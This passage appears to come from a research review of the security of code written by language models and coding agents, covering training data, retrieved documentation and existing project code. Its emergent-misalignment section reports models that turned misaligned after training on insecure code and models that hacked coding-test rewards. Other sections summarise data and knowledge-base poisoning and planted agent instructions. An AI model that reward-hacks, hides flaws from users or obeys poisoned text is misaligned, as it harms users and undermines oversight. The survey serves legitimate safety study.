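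The proof holds only under that 32-bit assumption. On an ordinary 64-bit computer, C normally does this multiplication in 64 bits, so the same value of `n` doesn't make the result wrap. The solver also can't determine whether an attacker can choose `n`. Blain and Noiseux ran seven examples, and six failed as predicted, which showed that some of the flaws were real. In one, an SQL injection extracted every record from a test database. But they chose those examples, and they founded the company that makes COBALT. The 55.8% is best understood as a rate for tasks chosen to be risky, judged by a strict tool. The study also left out the most capable models available at the time.

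The number of programs flagged depends heavily on the tool. In an earlier round of 250 programs, COBALT flagged 162, while two common scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged 19. Much of the difference comes from missing overflow checks, which the other two scanners hardly look for.

Blain and Noiseux repeated that round with a security hint that also told the models to guard against integer overflow. Flagged programs fell from 162 to 152. Password and encryption code improved a little, but memory allocation hardly changed. They suspect that public C code rarely includes an overflow check, so the models learned to treat unchecked code as normal. This explanation fits the result, but they didn't examine or change any training data.

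They also gave the models their own faulty programs to review, and the models identified the code as vulnerable in 70 of 89 cases. This supports the idea that models often fail to use relevant knowledge while writing. It could also explain why chatbots repaired more file servers in a follow-up message than they got right at first. But every program in this review had a flaw that the solver had proved, so the test doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly call safe code vulnerable.

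### Terraform written by models and by people

Terraform can accept a file as valid even if it creates an exposed server. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks for Amazon's cloud and checked the valid files with two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy. WizardCoder-33B, a small open model, produced valid files 77.8% of the time, but none of those files passed Checkov.

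Claude Opus 4 did better, but its results depended heavily on the scanner. When prompts listed the scanners' own rules, 23.1% of its valid files passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy. A file failed Checkov if it broke any rule, while the researchers counted only Trivy problems of medium severity or higher. Neither figure measures how many files were exploitable or what the model does when the prompt doesn't mention security.

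Human-written files often fail such checks too, so these scores need to be compared with scores for people's files. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same three scanners on 1,196 files from twelve model configurations and 634 human-written files from three public repositories. The files were in Terraform and three similar formats. Shaw counted findings per resource, such as a server or storage bucket, and compared files of similar size.

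The models did worse. Their files had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human ones, depending on the configuration. The difference was largest in the smallest files:

| Resources in the file | Findings per resource, relative to human files |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3 to 5 | 2.3 times |
| 6 to 10 | 1.8 times |
| 11 to 20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

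The prompts explain part of the three- to fourfold difference between models and engineers, so that difference overstates how careless the models are. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for an insecure state, such as a server with its remote-login port open to the internet. A model that did as asked got a finding. When Shaw removed these prompts, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate.

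Only 15 prompts could reveal a model's own defaults, because they described a task without asking for either a safe or an unsafe setting. On these prompts, the models' rate was 4.0 times the human rate. An independent researcher who sorted the prompts by slightly different rules put 10 in this group, which lowered the ratio to 2.5. Shaw accepts that the study can't measure models' default behaviour.

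The human files were also a poor match because they were not written for the same tasks, and many were examples that may have been deliberately small. The program that counted resources missed many resources in the models' Kubernetes and CloudFormation files. That raised the findings per resource and put those files in too small a size group, so the 4.9 in the table is probably too high.

For Terraform, where the counting worked best, model-written files averaged 4.60 findings per resource and human-written ones averaged 2.75. The model-written files were about ten times as large, and larger files generally have fewer findings per resource, so comparing files of similar size would probably widen the difference. The model-written files therefore seem to be worse than these human-written ones, but by an uncertain amount.

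Extra reasoning made only a small difference. On simple tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 with its built-in thinking mode had 13% fewer findings per resource than without it. Prompting it to think step by step had no measurable effect.

Shaw suggests that the gap may come from training on public code with permissive defaults. Simple imitation does not easily explain the gap, because the human files also came from public repositories, and a model that reproduced average public code should do about as well as that code. The three repositories may be better than average, or the models may combine settings in ways that people seldom do. Earlier checks of public Terraform code also found that statements granting all privileges were very rare, which makes direct imitation less convincing.

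### Model answers next to Stack Overflow answers

Studies that compare the security of code written by models and by people often contradict each other. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, attribute much of this disagreement to unequal conditions. In one study they review, the models received a description and function header taken from the finished human code, so they started with a different task from the human programmers. In another, one person wrote all the human code.

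In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) made a more equal comparison by giving ChatGPT questions that people had already answered on Stack Overflow. They gave GPT-3.5 Java security questions from 2008 to 2017. CodeQL could analyze only the snippets that compiled, which left 108 pairs of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow snippets.

| | ChatGPT | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
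| Snippets with at least one finding | 87 of 108 | 83 of 108 |
| Findings in total | 248 | 302 |
| Weak encryption or hashing | 95 | 122 |
| Passwords or keys written into the code | 36 | 20 |
| Faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) | 13 | 12 |

ChatGPT's code had fewer findings in total, but slightly more of its snippets had at least one. The paper reports the difference in totals as statistically significant, but the test it used assumes that findings in the same snippet are independent. A test that compared the snippets in pairs found no significant difference. The totals also include ordinary quality problems, such as code that never runs. The two sources therefore seem about equally unsafe on these questions.

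Only a quarter of the distinct findings appeared in both answers in a pair, so ChatGPT seldom repeated the flaws of the answer it was paired with. It could still have learned its flaws from other answers. Some may also have come from the question rather than from training, because the prompt contained the complete question and people often include their own faulty code when they ask for help.

More recent models also make different mistakes from people. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human and model-written C. Race conditions were more common in code from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss than in human code (5,231 cases against 3,089), as were flaws that let an attacker run system commands (1,088 against 598). Reading past the end of a block of memory was less common. If the models only reproduced the mix of flaws in human code, the two mixes would probably be more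 alike, though the human sample may differ from the models' training data.

### What happens when researchers filter the training data

To find out whether flaws in public code cause the flaws in model output, researchers have to change the training data and keep everything else the same.

In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) used Bandit to check 113,811 Python functions from a public collection. Bandit flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%, for problems such as outdated hash functions, passwords written in the code and web requests without a time limit. They then trained two models with the same design and settings, one on the full set and the other on the 106,846 functions that weren't flagged.

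Both models received five prompts for tasks that invite security mistakes, such as encrypting text or running a system command. Most of the output was unusable. For the system command prompt, both models repeated the same few lines and never ran anything. For the encryption prompt, neither wrote any encryption code.

The two models differed clearly on only one prompt, which was to check whether a user exists in a database. The model trained on the full set inserted the username directly into the database command, which allows SQL injection. The model trained on the filtered set used a `?` as a placeholder, which lets the database treat the username as data. But this model repeated the same condition about ten times, and its function needed repairs before it could work.

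Xia and Alalfi call this "weak but supporting evidence", and even that may be too strong. They ran each prompt three times, but the answers were identical, so the repeats added no information. They trained each version only once, so random variation between the two runs could have produced the one contrast. A third model, trained after removing 6,965 functions at random, would have helped show whether the security filter mattered.

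The experiment also filtered only the data used for further training. Both models started from CodeT5, which had already learned from a great deal of unfiltered public code. Bandit misses some faults, so even the filtered set wasn't fully clean. The result can't show what would happen if a developer filtered the pretraining data of a large modern model.

There is better evidence that adding bad examples to training data does harm. Morkonda and colleagues cite experiments in which a small amount of deliberately planted code made vulnerable output significantly more likely. In one, attackers could make a code-completion tool suggest AES encryption in ECB mode, the same mistake that was common in Android apps. But these experiments tested data poisoning, and careless public code is less focused and usually appears alongside safe examples of the same task.

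### Fine-tuning on security examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than pretraining, so researchers can test it more often.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared fine-tuning on secure code with three ways of changing the prompt. They tested five models, including GPT-5, on ten unfinished programs in four languages and checked the results with CodeQL. Fine-tuning removed the most weaknesses. All the methods eliminated SQL injection, which has a standard repair, but they were less successful with missing checks on user input, where the right check depends on what the program is for. Some repairs introduced new weaknesses, often in the checking code the model had just added.

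Li and colleagues applied the method to configuration scripts. As Li, Grella and colleagues (2025), in *GenSIAC*, report, they fine-tuned CodeLlama to recognise nine weaknesses, including empty passwords, "admin by default" and database servers open to every address. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct (precision, P) with the share of real weaknesses it finds (recall, R):

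F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score rose from at most 0.303 to as high as 0.858, while GPT-4 without this training scored at most 0.592. A much smaller model could therefore learn from suitable examples to outperform a larger one on this task.

The score measures whether the model recognises a weakness while writing or inspecting a script, so a high score doesn't mean the script is safe. Some weaknesses can't be repaired without information from the user. If a request calls for a database account but gives no password, the best the model can do is write a placeholder and warn about it. The warning is useful, but an agent that runs the script without asking anyone would still leave the placeholder in place.

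Training for security doesn't always carry over to larger programs. *SecPI* (2026) trained models to include security in their reasoning. On BaxBench, these models had the highest share of secure code, but few of their programs both worked and were secure. Their training used small, self-contained problems rather than complete back ends.

These results show that training examples can make code safer. They don't prove that unsafe examples caused the original flaws, since a model might leave out a check for several reasons and still learn from fine-tuning to include it.

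### Insecure code and behaviour outside coding

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests. This is direct evidence that training on insecure examples can make a model write insecure code, at least when every example contains a flaw.

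The model's behaviour also changed on subjects unrelated to code. When the researchers asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AI should control people. This happened in about 20% of answers to eight selected questions and about 6% of answers to a larger set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment because harmful behaviour appeared in areas that the training hadn't covered.

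In a control experiment, the researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on this version showed almost no misalignment. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It also mattered that the assistant in the original version was harming someone who had asked for help, rather than doing what the user wanted.

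Later studies found the same effect with other material. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo et al., 2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sports, at rates of up to 40%. The *Nature* version of the original work, published in January 2026, reported rates as high as 50% in some models. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also began to misbehave in other ways. Telling the model during training that such cheating was acceptable largely prevented this, which fits the control with the security class.

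The experiments don't show that insecure snippets on Stack Overflow make models malicious, because the fine-tuning data differed from public code. Every fine-tuning example had a flaw, and the assistant always hid it from the user. Public code mixes flawed examples with safe ones. For instance, Bandit flagged about 6% of the functions that Xia and Alalfi checked. People who post `verify=False` are also usually trying to help, and others often reply with a warning.

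The proportion of bad examples also matters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) mixed good and bad examples and found that the effect appeared only once the share of bad ones reached roughly a quarter to three-quarters, depending on the subject. Training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed it. After pretraining on public code, models get far more training than that in how to behave as an assistant.

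The original GPT-4o is a more direct comparison. Its pretraining very likely included large amounts of careless public code, yet it gave almost no misaligned answers to the same questions. That code may have affected how the model programs, but it didn't produce the broad change that followed training on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users flawed code without telling them.

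## Experiments that change what a model reads from documentation

A model that looks something up can draw on both its training and the page it reads. Researchers can test the page's effect by changing it while keeping the model and the task the same, much as similar programmers were given different sources in the Android experiment. This is far cheaper than training a new model.

### How a passage gets into the context

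Suppose someone asks for a Java program that opens an encrypted connection. A retrieval system has already cut its documents into passages, often a few hundred words long. It turns the request into a search query, sometimes by reusing the request's wording, and scores every passage against that query. It then adds the top few passages, perhaps five, to the model's context alongside the request, and the model writes the program.

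There are two common ways to score passages. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, favours passages that contain many of the query's words and adjusts for their length. Search by meaning uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system then compares the query's vector q with the passage's vector p:

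similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction. This method can match "encrypted connection" to a passage about "TLS sockets", although the two phrases share no words.

Neither score measures security, so an insecure passage can easily rank first. *CoQuIR* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 search models on pairs of good and bad code for the same purpose. In one pair, the only important difference was the length of an encryption key, 2,048 bits in the safe version and 1,024 in the unsafe one. Even the best models often failed to rank the better code higher. Further training on such pairs improved their rankings without making the results less relevant.

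Because the documents are cut into pieces, the system may also retrieve an unsafe snippet from one section without the warning against it in the next.

A search can also miss a safe passage that is in the collection, so the model never reads it. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn et al., 2026) gives the example of a request for a C program that lists a folder's contents using the `ls` command. The tested model put the folder's name directly into a shell command, so a name containing a second command would make the program run that too. The model needed a passage about command injection, but the request mentions only folders and listing, so an ordinary search is likely to return more code for listing folders.

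SEEK has a model predict the likely weaknesses, then searches for material on them. On one benchmark, this raised the share of programs that were both working and secure from 64.7% to 77.5%, compared with 73.4% for ordinary similarity search. *RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) has the model write a draft and then search using the functions the draft calls, because a draft often shows risks not mentioned in the request.

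A passage in the context can strongly affect what a model writes. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested models on software libraries that had changed. Structured documentation improved the results more than using a larger model or prompting the model to reason. But old usage still accounted for 16.4% of the failures to adopt a change, so models sometimes still follow what they learned in training.

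### Java security code with and without documentation

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of security documentation in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*. They chose 12 security functions in Java, such as encrypting data, deriving a key from a password and checking a server's certificate. They worded each task in three ways and asked each of two models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.5, for 30 programs per wording under each of 11 conditions, which produced 23,760 programs.

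The researchers counted a program as valid if it compiled and used the required part of Java. They then looked for 13 kinds of misuse, including fixed keys, outdated hash functions and missing certificate checks. The first author reviewed every valid program by hand and compared the results with those of a static analysis tool.

When the models received only the task description, 58.5% of Llama's valid programs and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's contained a misuse. The rates varied greatly by task. Every valid Llama program for certificate validation had a misuse, while none for digital signatures did. The riskiest tasks require several decisions that the request leaves open, such as where a password comes from or how to check the server's name.

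For the other conditions, Lu and colleagues built a collection of 2,954 passages:

| Source | Passages |
|---|---|
| Official developer guides | 1,645 |
| Official reference pages for Java's functions | 1,269 |
| Complete code examples | 20 |
| Descriptions of known mistakes | 13 |
| General guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation | 7 |

The researchers tried one keyword search and three versions of search by meaning, each adding five passages to the prompt. In other conditions, the prompt included either passages the first author had chosen by hand or only a security hint. The rates below are calculated from the changes the researchers report.

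| Added to the task description | Llama: valid programs with a misuse | GPT-5.5: valid programs with a misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Security hint | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Passages from keyword search | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Passages from search by meaning | 25.8% to 29.5% | 5.6% to 14.2% |
| Passages chosen by hand | 21.5% | 9.1% |

Search by meaning cut the misuse rate by 29.0 to 32.7 percentage points for Llama and by 22.4 to 31.0 points for GPT-5.5. Both models had presumably seen a lot of Java security code in training, but reading about the subject still made a large difference.

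For GPT-5.5, the passages may have worked partly as a reminder. The hint alone halved its misuse rate, although the hint's only technical content was advice to avoid outdated methods. Keyword search found at least one of the hand-picked passages for only half of the task descriptions, yet GPT-5.5 did about as well with keyword search as with the weakest search by meaning. Llama gained little from either the hint or keyword search, so it probably depended more on getting the right passage.

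### Guides, examples and lists of mistakes

Lu and colleagues also ran four conditions that each limited the search to one type of source. All four used the same search by meaning, based on a Qwen embedding model. The "usable" columns below give the share of all programs that were valid and had no detected misuse.

| Source searched | Llama: misuse | Llama: usable | GPT-5.5: misuse | GPT-5.5: usable |
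|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 37.4% | 36.6% | 59.8% |
| Whole collection | 27.8% | 70.3% | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| Reference pages | 45.7% | 46.3% | 23.1% | 75.6% |
| Developer guides | 39.4% | 48.4% | 14.0% | 85.6% |
| Code examples | 21.4% | 76.7% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Known mistakes | 29.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 94.1% |

Llama did best with code examples. With developer guides, 79.9% of its programs were valid, compared with 90.1% with nothing to read. Android programmers who had only the official documentation had similar trouble getting code to work.

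GPT-5.5 did best with the descriptions of mistakes, which explain each error, its consequence and how to avoid it. None of the 1,016 valid programs it wrote with them had a detected misuse. The human experiments suggested that a safe example works better than a warning. Llama's results fit that finding, but GPT-5.5's do not.

The ranking of the sources is uncertain, though, because the study had only 12 underlying tasks. Nearly all the differences between a single source and the whole collection could be due to the choice of tasks. The exception was GPT-5.5's improvement with the list of mistakes, but that was also the least fair comparison. The list came from the benchmark's creators and covered the same kinds of misuse that the reviewer later looked for, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would avoid mistakes missing from the list.

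The search methods returned very different passages from the same collection. Official guides made up 75.6% of the keyword search's results and 60.0% of those from OpenAI's embedding model. With Qwen, 62.2% of the results were code examples, although the collection had only 20 of them. The third embedding model, Jina, returned a mixture, including more of the descriptions of mistakes. On average, keyword search and Jina shared fewer than one of their five passages.

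Lu and colleagues measured these preferences but didn't test their causes. Keyword search favors pages that share words with the task, and the guides, which made up more than half of the collection, had long explanations worded much like the tasks. An embedding model's results depend on what its developers trained it to treat as similar. Qwen may place a request for a program close to a complete program that does the same job, while another model may place it close to an explanation. Two agents with the same documentation could therefore read different pages and write different code because they use different search tools.

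The study has other limits. GPT-5.5 ran without extended reasoning, and neither model could compile its program and try again, as a coding agent would. One person chose the reference passages and judged the programs. "No detected misuse" covers only the 13 listed kinds, so a program in that group could still have other flaws.

The collection was unusually good, which is the most important limit on what the study can show about careless documentation. The researchers checked the code examples with the static analysis tool and by hand, and removed any with a known misuse. Their results show that good text can make a model's code much safer, but they don't show what happens when the top result is an unsafe forum answer.

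### Using Stack Overflow's warnings to repair code

*SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) uses the warnings that people post under Stack Overflow answers to repair code that a model has already written. It draws on 43,338 Python answers with at least one comment containing a security-related word, and a smaller set for C. SOSecure finds answers with code similar to the model's and gives them to the model with their comments. The model may then revise its code or leave it unchanged.

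In one example, the model had written a web application that passes a visitor's text to the system shell with `shell=True`. SOSecure found an answer that used the same setting, where a commenter had warned that it allows command injection. After reading the comment, the model removed the setting.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini and checked the results with CodeQL. As a comparison, they asked the same model to review the code for security flaws without giving it any discussions. These are the counts for Python, worked out from the rates in the paper:

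| Source of the programs | Flawed programs | Fixed without discussions | Fixed with discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM, a security benchmark | 53 | 26 | 38 |
| LLMSecEval, another benchmark | 23 | 13 | 21 |
| LMSys, real conversations with chatbots | 240 | 90 | 232 |

Code injection accounted for 188 of the 240 flawed LMSys programs, and SOSecure fixed all of them, which raised its overall fix rate to 96.7%. The paper counts web applications left in debug mode as code injection and describes such cases as numerous, and each takes only a one-word change to fix. But among the other 52 programs, the model fixed 44 with the discussions and 22 without them, so the benefit wasn't limited to this easy repair.

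Path traversal, the flaw in the 2010 file server, was harder to fix. Across all the tests, including those in C, SOSecure fixed 5 of 12 path traversal cases, while the model alone fixed 1.

The follow-up, *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2026), examines what made the difference on the LMSys programs. Asking the model to revise its code without discussions fixed 41.2% of the flaws, and telling it the CWE category fixed 45.8%. The discussions therefore gave the model something that neither revision alone nor the name of the weakness did, perhaps an explanation of why a particular line was dangerous.

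Keyword search worked better than search by meaning here. Lu and colleagues found the opposite for Llama, probably because their queries were different. They searched with a description of the task, which may not contain the names a programmer needs. SOSecure searches with finished code, which contains exact names such as `shell=True`, and warnings are often about those names.

Some of the retrieved advice was unsafe. One commenter called it a "good habit" to leave the debugger on in such projects, but the model still turned it off. Other discussions recommended versions of the HTTPS encryption protocol that had since become obsolete, and in those cases the model only partly fixed the code. The model could reject some bad advice, but it had been told to look for security flaws. An agent reading the same comment while trying to get a website running might be less critical.

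The fix rates are also weak evidence that the repaired programs still work. The researchers had no functional tests for most of them, and in the follow-up they checked only ten revised programs per dataset by hand.

### Questions that contain unsafe code

Models warn about security flaws much less often when nobody asks them about security. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) gave three models 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained vulnerable code but asked about something else, and counted how often the answers warned about the flaw.

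One question was about stray characters at the end of web addresses in a script that called Requests with `verify=False`. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained how to remove the characters, but none mentioned that `verify=False` made the script accept any certificate.

Stack Overflow users had already pointed out the flaw in half of the questions. In the other half, where nobody had, the researchers changed variable names and other details to make the models less likely to recognise the code from training.

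| Questions | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users had pointed out the flaw (150) | 42 warnings | 33 | 60 |
| Nobody had pointed it out, code altered (150) | 19 | 18 | 25 |

The counts in the first row may be higher because the models had learned the users' warnings in training. But the flaws that people noticed may also have been more obvious, and only the second group had altered code, so the comparison can't establish the cause. The models warned most often about passwords and keys written into code or logs, and hardly ever about path traversal.

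These models date from 2024, so current ones may well give more warnings. The experiment is still informative because its prompts resemble what an agent usually encounters, where the material contains an unsafe line but the task is about something else. In a test with 50 of the questions, adding a phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" somewhat increased the number of warnings.

### Nobody seems to have tested ordinary unsafe documentation

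No published experiment appears to have given a coding agent a real page of insecure documentation and compared the result with what the agent produced from a corrected version. The nearest evidence is *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They present it as a study of attacks, but the flaws in the code were real programmers' mistakes.

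The researchers took 12,053 functions from public projects, each in a vulnerable version and a later, fixed one. They filled a search collection with the fixed versions and asked models to write functions from descriptions, with one retrieved example as a guide. They then added vulnerable versions to the collection and repeated the test.

With only fixed code in the collection, 26% of GPT-4o's functions were vulnerable. When the researchers added one vulnerable function chosen to match each request, the share rose to 42%. The search returned vulnerable code for only 38% of the requests. If the rate stayed the same for the other requests, it must have risen by about 40 percentage points where the model read a vulnerable example.

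In another condition, the researchers chose the vulnerable functions without knowing the requests. This is closer to ordinary public code, where nobody has placed a bad example to match a particular request. When the researchers added a number of these functions equal to 20% of the collection, the search returned vulnerable code 9% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate rose to 32%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical web page. The collection contained the fixed version of the function the model had to write, and often the vulnerable version too, so copying was unusually easy. Another language model judged whether the output was vulnerable, and manual checks found it was only 77% to 81% accurate. The tested models are also old. Still, the experiment shows that unsafe code can affect a model's output even when the code wasn't written by an attacker.

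In a later study, *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used collection of public code and found that 684 of 841 Java examples involving random numbers (81.3%) used a weak generator, which is dangerous if the result is a password. They built their search collection from fixed code instead, so that existing flaws wouldn't obscure the effect of the attacks they were studying. This was sensible for their purpose, but it meant they didn't test the effect of the original collection.

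Agents read unscreened instructions in practice. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined 48,682 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Risky installation commands were at least 6.6 times as common in the instruction files that agents read as in the separate installation scripts. But their test of 200 skills with a live agent used instructions planted by an attacker, not careless commands written by the skills' own developers. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that agents often install what is listed in a project's setup documents without checking where it comes from, but an attacker had edited those documents too.

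The evidence is better for unsafe code already in a project than for unsafe documentation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared agents working beside secure and insecure code. A similar test of documentation would be simple to set up. Researchers could ask an agent to write a file server while giving it Mozilla's old page with the path traversal flaw, the corrected page or no page, and then attack the resulting servers.

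## Experiments that change the existing code an agent works beside

A coding agent usually starts in a project with existing code, and it reads some of it before writing its own. If it imitates what it reads, it can copy old flaws into new code. Researchers can test this by giving an agent the same task in two copies of a project that differ only in whether similar code nearby is secure.

### Early tests with code completion

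*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) ran a small version of this test on GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code at the programmer's cursor. Copilot had to finish a Python function that removes an email address from a database. The researchers varied the file and counted the suggestions that allowed SQL injection.

| Code above the unfinished function | Vulnerable suggestions |
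|---|---|
| No similar function | 6 of 25 |
| A safe database function | 0 of 18 |
| An unsafe database function | 17 of 18 |

The test also included 14 other changes, such as misspelling words or using a different database library. Each of these led to between 4 and 13 vulnerable suggestions out of about 25. Adding "in a secure manner" to a comment led to 10 vulnerable suggestions out of 25, more than with the original file. The neighbouring function had by far the largest effect, but the test covered only one task and a tool that is now old.

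Ordinary bugs have a similar effect. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found that a single potential bug lowered one model's pass rate by more than 50%. But when a model repeats a bug, it may have learned the original in training rather than copied it from nearby code, as *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) points out.

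Code that programmers have disabled by turning it into comments can still influence a model. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, found such code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects. When they placed faulty disabled code near the spot where the coding tools Copilot and Cursor had to write, faulty output became more common, reaching up to 58%. Labelling the disabled code "Vulnerable" made little difference, and telling the tools to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 22%. Only about a fifth of the test cases involved security, so these figures mostly describe general code quality.

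Newer editors also predict a programmer's next edit from recently viewed files and recent changes. Lyu, Tang and colleagues explain in *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) that the record of changes includes edits the programmer has undone. An insecure line that the programmer deliberately removed can therefore still influence the next suggestion.

### Keeping the task fixed and changing the code around it

Completion tools work with whatever the editor gives them. An agent chooses which files to open, can run the code it writes and may be based on a much stronger model, so it might be less likely to copy bad examples. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (November 2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested this with five recent models.

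Their measure is the share of attempts that both work and resist the test attacks:

secure pass rate = attempts that pass the functional and security tests / all attempts

The researchers compared this rate between the two conditions:

gap = rate beside secure code − rate beside insecure code

The agent's task, instructions and tests are identical in both conditions, so a gap larger than chance variation must come from the surrounding code.

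In the first setting, agents built web back ends. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications from AutoBaxBench, each in four programming frameworks. Neighbouring folders contained up to five finished applications. The agent didn't need them and the prompt didn't mention them, but each shared at least one possible vulnerability class with the new application.

The researchers made a secure version of each neighbouring application by applying small patches to the insecure one, each fixing one weakness. Both versions passed the same functional tests. The agents also did each task with no neighbouring applications. Each agent attempted every task three times in each condition, for a total of 288 attempts per agent.

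The second setting used real C and C++ projects, where the agent had to fill in missing code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw. The researchers started with 1,507 cases from CyberGym, a collection of such flaws. In 804 of them, the original repair changed a single function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20. For each one, they made two versions of the project, one with the similar code secure and one with it insecure. Agents had five attempts at each version, so each percentage is out of 100 attempts.

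### A missing length check

One of the 20 cases comes from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The agent had to build the address of a file on a card by adding a two-byte number to the address of the parent folder. A safe version looks roughly like this:

```c
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
p->value[p->len++] = file->id / 256;
p->value[p->len++] = file->id % 256;
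```

The address is stored in `value`, which has room for a fixed number of bytes, and `len` counts the bytes already in use. Each of the last two lines writes one byte and increases the count. If `value` is already full, these lines write past its end into other memory. The first two lines prevent this by stopping when the address is too long. The task description explained how to build the address but didn't mention the limit.

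OpenSC has a nearly identical function for another type of card, MyEID. In the insecure version of the project, this function lacked the length check. GPT-5.6 Sol found the function, wrote that it "contains the same path-allocation pattern", and produced the same lines without a check. The program then crashed on the test input. In the secure version, where the MyEID function had the check, the same model wrote that it would copy the block "verbatim". It copied the check with the rest of the block, and the program did not crash on the test input.

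GPT-5.6 Sol used the same method both times, so the secure result doesn't show that it had thought about the length of the address.

### How much the neighbouring code mattered

In the web setting, all three agents wrote somewhat less secure code when the neighbouring code was insecure, and more secure code when it was secure, than when there was none. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The figures for Claude Opus 5 with secure neighbouring code and GPT-5.6 Sol with insecure neighbouring code are calculated from the published averages and gaps.

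| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

A change of 3.4 points is about ten attempts out of 288, so chance could explain the decline for any one agent. The average gap of 7.8 points between secure and insecure neighbours is stronger evidence. Both effects grew when the researchers increased the number of neighbours from one to five while telling the agents to follow the existing style.

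The differences were much larger in the C and C++ projects. All five agents did worse beside insecure code, by 25 to 49 points and by 35.4 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, scoring 91% beside secure code and 42% beside insecure code.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when an agent has to rely on existing code to do its task. An agent has to study OpenSC to fill a gap in it, whereas it can write a new web application without opening the neighbouring ones. The choice of cases probably also contributed, because the researchers selected places where a serious mistake was possible and similar code existed elsewhere. The difference would probably be smaller for a typical programming task.

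The C and C++ experiment also had no neutral condition, because removing all the surrounding code would have made the task impossible. Some of the 35.4 points may come from secure examples improving the code, as they did in the web setting, but the results don't show how much. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a study of how project code affects generated code, uses one possible baseline, in which the model sees only the file it has to complete.

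The sample is also small. The 20 cases come from five projects, and six are from the video software FFmpeg. Repeating each case five times measures an agent's consistency but gives little evidence about other projects. The functional check was also weak, since an attempt passed if the project compiled, even if the new code did the wrong thing. Results for all five agents moved in the same direction by at least 25 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

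### Which flaws spread

Sun and colleagues tested whether an agent becomes careless in a careless project by placing the new web application beside others whose weaknesses couldn't occur in it. For example, a neighbouring application might allow SQL injection while the new one had no test for that flaw. Even when the researchers told agents to follow the existing style, the neighbouring applications caused only small changes, in no consistent direction.

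They also made the neighbouring code insecure in one vulnerability class and kept it secure in the others. Agents then wrote more flaws of that class, especially path traversal, cross-site scripting and poor password protection, while flaws in other classes changed little. Agents therefore seem to reuse particular solutions that fit the task rather than lower their general standard of security.

### Asking the agent to be careful

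The researchers tried giving agents three additional instructions. One was to follow the project's structure and code style. Another was to be careful with existing code and not bring in its bugs. The third was a security hint to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

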